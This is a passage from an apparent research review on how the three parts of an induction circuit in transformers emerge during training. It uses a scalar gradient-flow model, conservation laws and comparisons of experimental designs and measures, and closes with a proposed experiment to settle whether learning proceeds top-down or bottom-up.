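As before, α is the previous-token memory, β the matching memory and γ the output memory. The term 1/N is what the second layer retrieves of the right token under uniform attention. The constant δ is the weak trace of the previous token that uniform first-layer attention leaves behind. (It has nothing to do with the stored association that Musat and colleagues call δ.) Under gradient flow, the three numbers change at the rates

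$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = (1-f)\left(\frac{1}{N}+\beta(\delta+\alpha)\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = (1-f)\,\gamma\,(\delta+\alpha), \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} = (1-f)\,\gamma\,\beta$$

As in the item-label proof, γ can move at once, β has to wait for γ, and α has to wait for both.

The same product appears with full matrices in the last step of a proof by Bietti and colleagues. They assume that the output and matching memories already hold the right pairs, with strengths $c_O$ and $c_K$, and take one gradient step on the previous-token memory from zero. For a long sequence and a large vocabulary, the score that position t then gives to position t − 1 is roughly

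$$\frac{\eta\,c_O\,c_K}{T\,t}\;P(\text{the trigger is at position } t-1)$$

where η is the step size and T the sequence length. The factor 1/t comes from uniform attention, which gives each of t positions a share of only 1/t, so raising one score moves little attention. Position 200 gets a twentieth of the update that position 10 gets, even if the trigger is equally likely to come just before either. In their experiments with 256-token sequences, the previous-token memory did form much faster for the first 64 positions than for later ones. Bietti and colleagues explain this by the first occurrence of a trigger, which usually comes early. The 1/t in their own formula is a second reason.

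### Starting from zero

With N = 10, δ = 0.05 and a step size of 1, the first three steps from zero are:

| Step | γ | β | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.297 | 0.0147 | 0.00097 |

Each part starts one step after the part it depends on, so the order is strictly top-down. After three steps, γ is about 20 times as large as β, and β is about 15 times as large as α.

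The lead of β over α doesn't last, however. Multiplying the rate of β by β gives the same result as multiplying the rate of α by δ + α. Under gradient flow the two squares therefore grow by equal amounts, and their difference never changes:

$$(\delta+\alpha)^2 - \beta^2 = \delta^2$$

It follows that β is always ahead of α, but by less than δ. When β reaches 0.5, α is already at about 0.45. A similar calculation gives the output memory:

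$$\gamma^2 = \beta^2 + \frac{2}{N}\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\left(\frac{\beta}{\delta}\right)$$

γ passes 0.5 at a training time of about 5.1, β at 8.1 and α at 8.2. When β reaches 0.5, γ is already about 0.92.

β and δ + α amplify each other, which closes the gap between them. Their sum grows at a rate proportional to its size, while their difference shrinks at the same relative rate. Their initial difference therefore soon becomes small compared with their combined growth.

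The apparent learning order in the same run therefore depends on how it is measured. Comparing the first few gradients shows a top-down order, but saving the model once per unit of time and applying a threshold of 0.5 will probably show the output memory arriving first and the other two arriving together, much as Reddy saw in his full network.

### Changing one condition at a time

The next table shows what happens under gradient flow when only one condition changes. The last row adds a second change to the one in the row above.

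| Condition | Time when α reaches 0.5 | β at that time | γ at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three start at zero | 8.2 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| α starts at 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| β and γ stay fixed at 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| β stays fixed at 0.01, γ at 1 | 56 | 0.01 | 1 |
| α has a separate reward | 5.6 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| α has a separate reward, and the circuit's gradients are a tenth as large | 14 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

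The run from zero resembles the proof by Muşat and colleagues and Reddy's simplified loss.

**Starting with a partly trained first layer.** If α starts at 0.2, it passes 0.5 just before β does. β still grows faster than α throughout, and α still can't move until β and γ are above zero. α gets there first only because it starts closer to 0.5, and any starting value above about 0.18 is enough. This is close to the setting of Chen and colleagues, whose theorem starts from first-layer heads that already favour the right distances. If an experiment starts with a partly trained first layer and finds that this layer finishes first, the result is mostly due to the starting values.

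Random starting weights give a smaller push, and sometimes in the wrong direction. In Bietti and colleagues' 128-dimensional model, a random matching matrix gives each token an accidental match of around ±0.09 with its own tagged copy. But the previous-token memory stores only positions, so all tokens train it together and their accidental matches partly cancel. For 65 equally common characters, the average would be about ±0.01. The first layer starts to learn as soon as the output memory does if this average is positive, but if it is negative, gradient descent first pushes the first layer away from the previous token until the match turns positive. In the scalar model, a starting β of this size hardly matters because δ is five times larger.

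Larger starting values can matter. The gradient depends on the match, which would explain why, in the three-layer models of Musat and colleagues, a strong early match helped a circuit that shared only the previous-token memory.

When the layers above are finished or fixed, represented here by holding β and γ at 1, α starts to change immediately, at a rate of 0.85. The last step of Bietti and colleagues' proof treats a case of this kind. Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments come close but don't include this exact case.

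Nichani and colleagues also hold the upper layer fixed, but with a weak match. The fourth row is modeled on this setup, with β = 0.01. α again grows from the first step, but at only about 0.009, so it takes 56 units of time, compared with less than one under the strong match. As in their own task, the match would start faster than α if it were free to change, with β growing at 0.045, five times the rate of α.

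**A reward that bypasses the circuit.** In ordinary text, attention to the previous token also helps complete familiar words and phrases. Adding a term to the loss represents this:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa(1-\alpha)^2$$

With κ = 0.05, α starts to grow at a rate of 0.05 while β and γ are still zero. It passes 0.5 after γ but before β. The reward also helps the match, because β's gradient is proportional to δ + α. The whole circuit forms sooner, and this time the bottom-up order comes from the gradients rather than the starting weights.

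The last row combines this reward with competition from a stored association, which Musat and colleagues showed to shrink the induction circuit's gradient. Without the separate reward, shrinking all three gradients equally would slow the run without changing its path or the order of learning. With the reward, α keeps growing while the other two grow slowly, and it passes 0.5 before γ reaches 0.15. A language model that learns common phrases early could be in this situation, since the phrases both reward previous-token attention and leave less loss for the circuit to reduce. This would explain why previous-token attention develops so far ahead in the two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues, but the value of κ here is made up, and nobody has measured it in that model.

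One observation by Bietti and colleagues could reflect such a reward from outside the circuit, but doesn't require one. They compared training on random successors for the trigger tokens with training on successors that ordinary character statistics already made likely. With the likely successors, the matching and output memories were less accurate, while the recall score of the previous-token memory was about the same. They explain that a previous-token head is useful at all positions, whichever successors the data contains. Alternatively, the first layer may need fewer good examples, because a successful match on any token trains the same positions there, whereas the matching memory has to store a separate pair for every trigger.

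### Feedback loops

Bietti and colleagues also noticed the mutual amplification. They trained only the circuit's three matrices, only on the predictable successors of triggers, and froze some of the matrices for the first 300 iterations. The key-query matrices learned nothing while the output memory was frozen, but the output memory learned the right pairs even when attention was still close to uniform. The matching memory was easier to learn with the first layer frozen than the first layer was with the matching memory frozen. Training both key-query memories together nevertheless seemed to help, "possibly due to helpful feedback loops".

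The scalar model reproduces each of these results. With γ frozen at zero, no parameter changes. With β frozen at zero, α never gets a gradient. With α frozen at zero, β still reaches 0.5, but it takes about 15 units of time instead of 8.1. The match can therefore begin without the first layer, but the first layer nearly halves the time it takes.

Bietti and colleagues cite *Backward Feature Correction* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) for the idea of feedback. That paper studies a different kind of network and describes two processes that occur when all layers train at once. In forward feature learning, a higher layer builds on what lower layers have already learned. In backward feature correction, the lower layers improve because the higher layers have learned something. Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the second process with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. When they trained only its first layer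 for 80 epochs (passes over the data), the layer learned some meaningful image features and then stopped improving. Its features improved again when they let the other layers train as well.

Their explanation differs from the one that applies to the induction circuit. In their example, the function to be learned contains a simple part, $g = x_1^4 + 2x_2^4$, which appears a second time inside a more complicated term:

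$$g + \tfrac{1}{10}\,(g + x_3^2)^2$$

The lower part of the network should learn only g, and the upper part should learn the rest. If the lower part trains alone, training also pushes it to fit the last term, and it may learn something like $(x_1^2 + \sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2)^2 + 2x_2^4$, which wrongly includes $x_3$. Once the upper part has learned the last term, that term no longer contributes to the error, and the lower part can drop $x_3$.

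In backward feature correction, the lower layer has a gradient from the beginning. It learns too much, and the upper layer's progress removes the reason for the excess. The first layer of the induction circuit has a different problem, which is that it learns too little because it lacks a gradient until the upper layer supplies one. Backward feature correction is therefore good evidence that upper layers can improve lower ones, but it doesn't support top-down order. If anything, the networks of Allen-Zhu and Li learn from the bottom up. The final output adds up every layer's contribution, so each lower layer can reduce the error by itself, as α can with a separate reward. Their theorem also assumes that each deeper layer contributes much less than the one before. They justify this with a standard image-recognition task, in which a network with two hidden layers already classifies over 75%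 of the images, while going from seven layers to eight adds less than 1%.

An earlier paper in the same line of work, *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019), states that its result depends on training both hidden layers at the same time. Training the first layer, freezing it and then training the second would not work, because the first layer would keep its early errors. The staged proofs for induction circuits avoid this problem because their tasks have a single right answer for the first layer. In the task of Nichani and colleagues, a position's parent has the highest score from the start, and training the second layer does not change which position that is.

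Models trained on text may offer a closer parallel, since their previous-token heads seemed to shift from supporting familiar phrases to supporting the induction circuit. If the first layer changed roles after the second layer began matching tokens, the change would look more like a correction than a response to a first gradient. The ablations don't show whether the second layer caused the shift.

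### How far the balance between layers holds

The constant difference between $(\delta+\alpha)^2$ and $\beta^2$ is an example of a conservation law. Researchers first studied such laws in deep linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. If a network's output depends on two matrices $U$ and $V$ only through the product $UV^\top$, gradient flow keeps $U^\top U - V^\top V$ fixed whatever the data, so neither matrix can grow much larger than the other unless it started larger.

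In transformers, the law holds in some places but not others. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) derives all the conservation laws of a single attention layer with one head. Since attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, the growth of one matrix is tied to the growth of the other. The equal query and key weights in *How Transformers Get Rich* are a simple case of this. *Transformative or Conservative?* also proves that adding a residual connection around a block leaves the block's conservation laws unchanged.

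The balance between α and β differs in kind because it links two attention layers. Marcotte and colleagues show that in convolutional residual networks, no conservation law holds between consecutive linear layers in different residual blocks. That result concerns image networks. Their definition is also strict, since a law has to hold for every dataset and every starting point, while the balance in the scalar model holds for one particular loss. Still, no general principle forces the first and second layers of a transformer to stay balanced. The near-tie between α and β depends on how the small model is built.

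Even where a law holds, ordinary training only approximates it. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) notes that steps of finite size disrupt exact conservation, and Marcotte and colleagues derive an error bound proportional to the square of the step size. In the scalar model the error is easy to compute. A step of size η multiplies $(\delta+\alpha)^2 - \beta^2$ by

$$1 - \eta^2\gamma^2(1-f)^2$$

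The three steps in the first table shrink the difference from 0.0025 to 0.00238, about 5%. If the steps were a tenth as large, each would shrink it by a hundredth as much, but training would need ten times as many steps.

Weight decay also reduces the influence of the initial weights. A theorem by Marcotte and colleagues implies that, under weight decay, the difference between the squares of two factors in a product shrinks exponentially with training time. Early imbalances between query and key weights therefore fade instead of persisting throughout training.

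### Softmax attention, noise and several heads

The scalar model is linear in α, while real attention passes through a softmax, and this changes both gaps between the parts. In the three-parameter model of Muşat and colleagues, the rate of α is exactly

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \beta\;\frac{2N-2}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}\;\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

The fraction is the share of first-layer attention that does not yet go to the right item. It is close to 1 early in training, so α does not grow as fast as β until β reaches about 1. In the scalar model, α grows as fast as β once β is well above δ. When β reaches 0.5, α is only about 0.12 in the softmax model with ten or more pairs, compared with 0.45 in the scalar model. The order in which the two key-query memories are learned is therefore clearer with softmax attention, at least when it is measured by when each weight crosses a threshold.

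Late in training, the fraction instead shrinks the gradient. Once 99% of the first layer's attention goes to the right item, the fraction is 0.01 and the gradient has almost vanished, even though the layers above work well. This is called softmax saturation. A small gradient on its own can therefore mean either that the first layer has finished learning or that it hasn't started because it has yet to receive a useful signal.

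The scalar model also underestimates the output memory's lead for long inputs. With N = 100 and δ = 0.005, it puts γ at only 0.60 when β reaches 0.5. In the softmax model, the lead widens with N because the match has to raise one position's attention against all the others. The scalar model leaves out this competition, so its figure of 0.92 for ten tokens shouldn't be used to predict the lead at other lengths.

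This analysis also omits noise. Real training estimates each gradient from a batch of examples, and the first-layer estimate includes the effects of accidental matches in a random second layer, which average out only over many batches. This noise could hide a small systematic push towards the previous token for a while, even if the push exists from the first step. A late rise in α therefore doesn't prove that its average gradient was zero at first.

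Several heads can reverse the order altogether. Suppose one previous-token head serves H second-layer heads, each with its own $\beta_h$ and $\gamma_h$, and their outputs add up. The first layer's gradient is then a sum over all of them, and the conserved quantity becomes

$$(\delta+\alpha)^2 - \sum_{h=1}^{H}\beta_h^2 = \delta^2$$

With four identical heads that start at zero, α reaches 0.5 when each $\beta_h$ is only about 0.27. The match still moves first, but each induction head passes the threshold after the previous-token head does. A similar division of labour occurred when Bietti and colleagues trained a version of their model with four heads in each layer. One first-layer head provided most of the previous-token attention, while the induction behaviour was spread over the second-layer heads. A study that scores heads one by one could find bottom-up order in such a model even if the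 first layer received its entire training signal through the second.

### What Adam might change

In plain gradient descent, a part with a tiny gradient moves by a tiny amount. Adam, an optimiser widely used to train transformers, instead divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of that gradient, so weights with small but steady gradients can move about as fast as weights with large ones. Since top-down order depends on the first layer's gradient being small, Adam could plausibly weaken that order.

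Marcotte and colleagues study a simplified Adam that uses the whole dataset at each step and keeps no running averages. This reduces it to sign descent, in which every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by the same fixed amount. In the scalar model with a step of 0.01, sign descent from zero moves γ in the first step, γ and β in the second, and all three parameters from the third on. They pass 0.5 at steps 50, 51 and 52, whereas ordinary gradient descent with the same step size takes about 505, 807 and 822 steps. The order is still top-down, but each part leads the next by only one step. If all three parameters start at the same tiny positive value instead of zero, they move together.

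The full Adam algorithm probably falls between these extremes. When a weight's gradient keeps changing sign from batch to batch, its running average is small compared with its typical size, so Adam takes small steps. If accidental matches still obscure the first layer's signal, that layer would make little progress until the growing match made the signal consistent. How long this takes depends on the batch size and the starting weights as much as on the circuit.

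There is also less theory available. For sign descent on a product of two numbers, Marcotte and colleagues find one conserved quantity, the difference of their absolute values. They found none in a numerical search on larger two-layer linear networks and an attention layer. Momentum, which adds a share of earlier steps to each new one, also has fewer conservation laws than plain gradient flow, and those that remain depend on time and on how fast the weights are moving.

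The experiments that follow the three parts most directly used plain or nearly plain gradient descent. Bietti and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, and Muşat and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent alone for their plots of the weights during training. Muşat and colleagues trained their ordinary transformer with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, but its final weights don't show when each part formed. Repeating the run once with each optimiser, from the same starting weights and with the weights saved at every step, would show whether the output memory is still learned first.

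## What each experimental design and measure can show about order

Some of the disagreement about order arises because the experiments had different designs. Holding a part at its starting value tests something different from supplying a finished version of it, and neither shows when that part would form in ordinary training. The choice of measure can also change which part seems to come first, even within a single run.

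### Freezing, staging, clamping and timing

Freezing a part at its starting value tests whether the other parts can learn without it. Bietti and colleagues used freezing to show that, on their task, the output memory must make some progress before the key-query memories can start learning. Their freezing runs don't show which of the two key-query memories forms first when both can change.

The result also depends on the frozen part's value. The first layer had difficulty learning when Bietti and colleagues froze the matching memory at its untrained value, but it can learn from the weak, correct match that Nichani and colleagues use.

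Staged training shows that a given order is sufficient to build the circuit, and opposite orders can both be sufficient. Nichani et al. and Chen et al. train the first layer's attention before the match. Bietti et al. also produce the circuit in the opposite order, taking one gradient step on the output memory, then one on the matching memory, then one on the previous-token memory. The first step works because the right successor of a repeated trigger always appears in the context and no other token is unusually common there, so an average over the context contains enough signal to train the output memory.

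The proofs don't even cover the same kind of input. Nichani and colleagues point out that the argument by Bietti and colleagues needs a vocabulary much larger than the context length, while their own assumes a context much longer than the vocabulary. (The experiments by Bietti and colleagues, with 65 characters and 256 positions, don't meet the condition for their own proof.)

Clamping supplies a part in perfect form and tests whether the time needed to learn that part was delaying the rest of the circuit. In the five-token task of Singh and colleagues, learning previous-token attention didn't delay the other parts, but this doesn't show whether previous-token attention normally forms early or late. It could form early enough not to delay them, or the task could hardly need it.

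A clamp can also make the remaining parts easier to learn. To supply a perfect output memory, the team used the head's raw attention scores for the two labels as the model's output scores and ruled out all other labels. A preference in the raw scores then affects the prediction without passing through the attention softmax. The model may therefore learn the match faster than it would with any real output memory.

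Training all the parts together and recording when each reaches a threshold is the only one of these designs that measures order directly. The result applies only to the task, starting weights and threshold used. For example, Muşat and colleagues justify starting from zero as a reasonable approximation to small random weights, but their theorem doesn't test this.

Timing also can't show that progress in one part caused another to form. Singh and colleagues criticize progress measures, which track one quantity through ordinary training, for this reason. In their toy model of three interacting vectors, two such measures showed one vector being learned suddenly, but it was learned smoothly when the researchers clamped the other two.

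### How the measure can reverse the order

Suppose a head chooses among ten positions. It gives the correct position a score of 0.1 and each of the others a score of 0. The correct position ranks first, so the recall score counts the pair as learned. But its share of the attention is only

$$\frac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0.1}+9} \approx 0.109$$

which is barely more than the 0.1 it would get under uniform attention. Multiplying the key-query weights by 10 raises the share to 23%, by 22 to 50%, and by 50 to 94%. The recall score is perfect in every case. With 256 positions, the sequence length that Bietti and colleagues use, a score of 0.1 would raise the correct position's share only from 0.39% to 0.43%.

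A part can therefore have a high recall score long before it has much effect on the model, while its attention score may stay low until long after its weights have started to grow. In the ten-position example, attention rises by 13 percentage points as the correct position's score goes from 0 to 1, by 71 points from 1 to 5, and by less than 6 points from 5 to 10. If a study measured one part by recall and another by attention, the comparison would be biased toward finding that the part measured by recall was learned first.

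Recall also depends on the researcher's guess about which pairs the matrix should store. When Bietti and colleagues trained all layers together, including one that learns ordinary character statistics, the output memory's recall rose quickly, although predictions from context improved only slightly at first. Later, recall fell slightly. They suggest that the layer for character statistics had started using signals from the induction head, so their guess no longer described the model accurately. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model had lost part of its output memory.

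Using the same measure for every part doesn't fully solve the problem, because the threshold can also change which part comes first. In the three-number model of Muşat and colleagues with 100 pairs, the relation between α (the previous-token memory) and β (the matching memory) implies that β is ahead until both reach about 2, and α is ahead after that. In the same run, a threshold of 1/2 therefore puts the matching memory first, while a threshold of 3 puts the previous-token memory first.

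Ablation has a different weakness. It detects a part only when the rest of the circuit can use it. In the illustrative model with the trace δ, deleting α lowers the correct prediction by γβα, and deleting β lowers it by γβ(δ + α). Both effects are tiny until all three parts have grown, and they are almost equal once α is much larger than δ. The two key-query memories would therefore appear to form at about the same time under ablation, even if one had started growing much earlier.

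An ablation can also miss a part that has already formed if other heads do the same job. In the trained network of Singh and colleagues, removing the strongest second-layer head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other single second-layer head hardly changed it. Yet the network could reach 98% accuracy with the strongest head as the only active head in the second layer.

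### Which disagreements remain

The table compares the main studies. "Assumed" means that the experimenters or the proof chose which part to train first.

| Study | Task | Parts trained | Starting weights | Joint or staged | Measure | Order found or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Text with trigger tokens | All three | Random | Joint, with some parts frozen for 300 steps | Recall score | Found: output, matching, previous-token |
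| Muşat and colleagues | Item-label pairs with new vectors | All three | Zero | Joint | Time to reach 1/2 | Found: output, matching, previous-token |
| Reddy | Item-label pairs with fixed labels | All three | Random | Joint | Attention and predicted labels | Found: output first, the others together |
| Edelman and colleagues, small model | Markov chains | Matching and previous-token | All entries equal | Joint | First gradient steps | Found: matching, previous-token |
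| Singh and colleagues | Picture labelling | All parts not clamped | Random | Joint | Loss curves | Found: output early, no clear order for the others |
| Nichani and colleagues | Sequences with a hidden graph | Previous-token and matching | Uniform first-layer attention, weak match | Staged | Convergence proof | Assumed: previous-token, matching |
| Chen and colleagues | Chains with several parents | Previous-token, matching and a feed-forward selector | First layer nearly trained, weak match | Staged | Attention shares and weight size | Assumed: previous-token, matching |
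| *How Transformers Get Rich* | 4-gram rule plus induction | All three | Equal small positive values | Staged | Error on each component | Assumed: previous-token first. Derived: output before matching |
| Hoogland and colleagues | Ordinary text | All weights | Random | Joint | Attention scores | Found: previous-token pattern before matching pattern |

Several bottom-up results are compatible with the claim that the output memory is learned first. The proofs by Nichani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, like the one in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, start with the output memory in place, so their bottom-up order concerns only the two key-query memories. Hoogland and colleagues didn't measure the output memory.

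The evidence for an early output memory also comes from several sources, including recall scores, the threshold theorem and Reddy's measurements of predicted labels. But the output memory can start forming first and still delay the circuit. Bietti and colleagues found that in-context learning was slower when there were few trigger tokens, or when the triggers were fixed and rare. They suspect that slow learning of the output memory caused both delays. Random triggers also slowed learning, which they attribute to the key-query matrices. The slowest part therefore depends on the data, as it did when Singh and colleagues varied the number of characters and labels.

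The view that the parts of an induction head develop together conflicts with claims that they develop in a strict order, mostly because some studies measure loss curves and attention patterns while others measure the weights themselves. It is still unclear how far one part leads the others in a full transformer.

The unresolved conflict is that the matching and previous-token memories appear in opposite orders in the toy models and in Hoogland and colleagues' language model. The toy-model studies differ from the language-model study in starting weights, data and measures, so comparing them can't show which difference reverses the order.

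### An experiment that could decide it

The simplified transformer of Bietti and colleagues would be a good basis for a test. Its embeddings and copying maps are fixed, so the target for each of the three parts is known in advance. The experiment would train all three parts from the first step, use the same optimiser and sequence length in every run, and vary only the starting strength of the matching memory and whether previous-token information is useful by itself.

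One measure could cover all three parts: the score of the right partner minus the average score of the wrong ones, averaged over all the pairs that a matrix should store. This average lead reflects the strength of the weights, which recall ignores, and it doesn't require the rest of the circuit to work. All three parts feed into a softmax, so the same formula applies to each, although the lead needed for a given share depends on the number of alternatives. If all wrong scores are equal, a 50% share requires a lead of 2.2 among ten positions and 5.5 among 256. Researchers should plot the whole curve for each part because a single threshold could again decide the result.

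The previous-token and output memories would start at zero. The matching memory would start as its target multiplied by −0.1, 0, 0.1 or 1. Multipliers of about ±0.1 give matches similar to those that occur by chance in a random 128-dimensional model, while 1 gives a strong match. A match that starts at 1 has already passed any low threshold, so the comparison should use growth since the start of training.

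The equations of Muşat and colleagues give a rough prediction for data in which previous-token information has no separate use. With 100 pairs and a match that starts at 0.1, β grows by about 0.9 while α grows from 0 to 0.5. With a match that starts at 1, β grows by only about 0.4 for the same growth in α. Accidental matches should therefore be too weak to make the first layer grow faster at the start, but a strong initial match should be enough.

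The task would use frequent, fixed triggers, which should make the output memory easier to learn and measure. One condition would follow Bietti and colleagues, who generate the rest of their text so that each character depends only on the one before it. Once the model knows the current character, the previous one doesn't help it predict the next. In the other condition, the character after a non-trigger would depend on both the current and the previous character. The feed-forward layer can read what the first-layer head has copied, so attention to the previous token would reduce the loss even without a match. The text in both conditions should be equally predictable overall, so that neither task is easier.

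Running every combination with several random seeds should be practical. Singh and colleagues trained their small network in about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, though the model here would use longer sequences.

Two recent studies come close to this design. In 2025, Muşat and colleagues trained all three parts together, but varied the context length rather than the starting match. In 2026, Musat and colleagues varied the starting match, but to see which of several circuits three-layer models ended up learning rather than which part they learned first.

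If the matching memory grows first when previous-token information has no separate use, and the previous-token memory grows first when that information does have one, then the difference in data explains the conflict. If the matching memory grows first in both conditions whenever it starts near zero, the early previous-token heads in language models may reflect how researchers measure attention rather than how the weights grow. If the previous-token memory grows first even when the matching memory starts at zero and previous-token information has no separate use, that would be direct evidence against top-down order.
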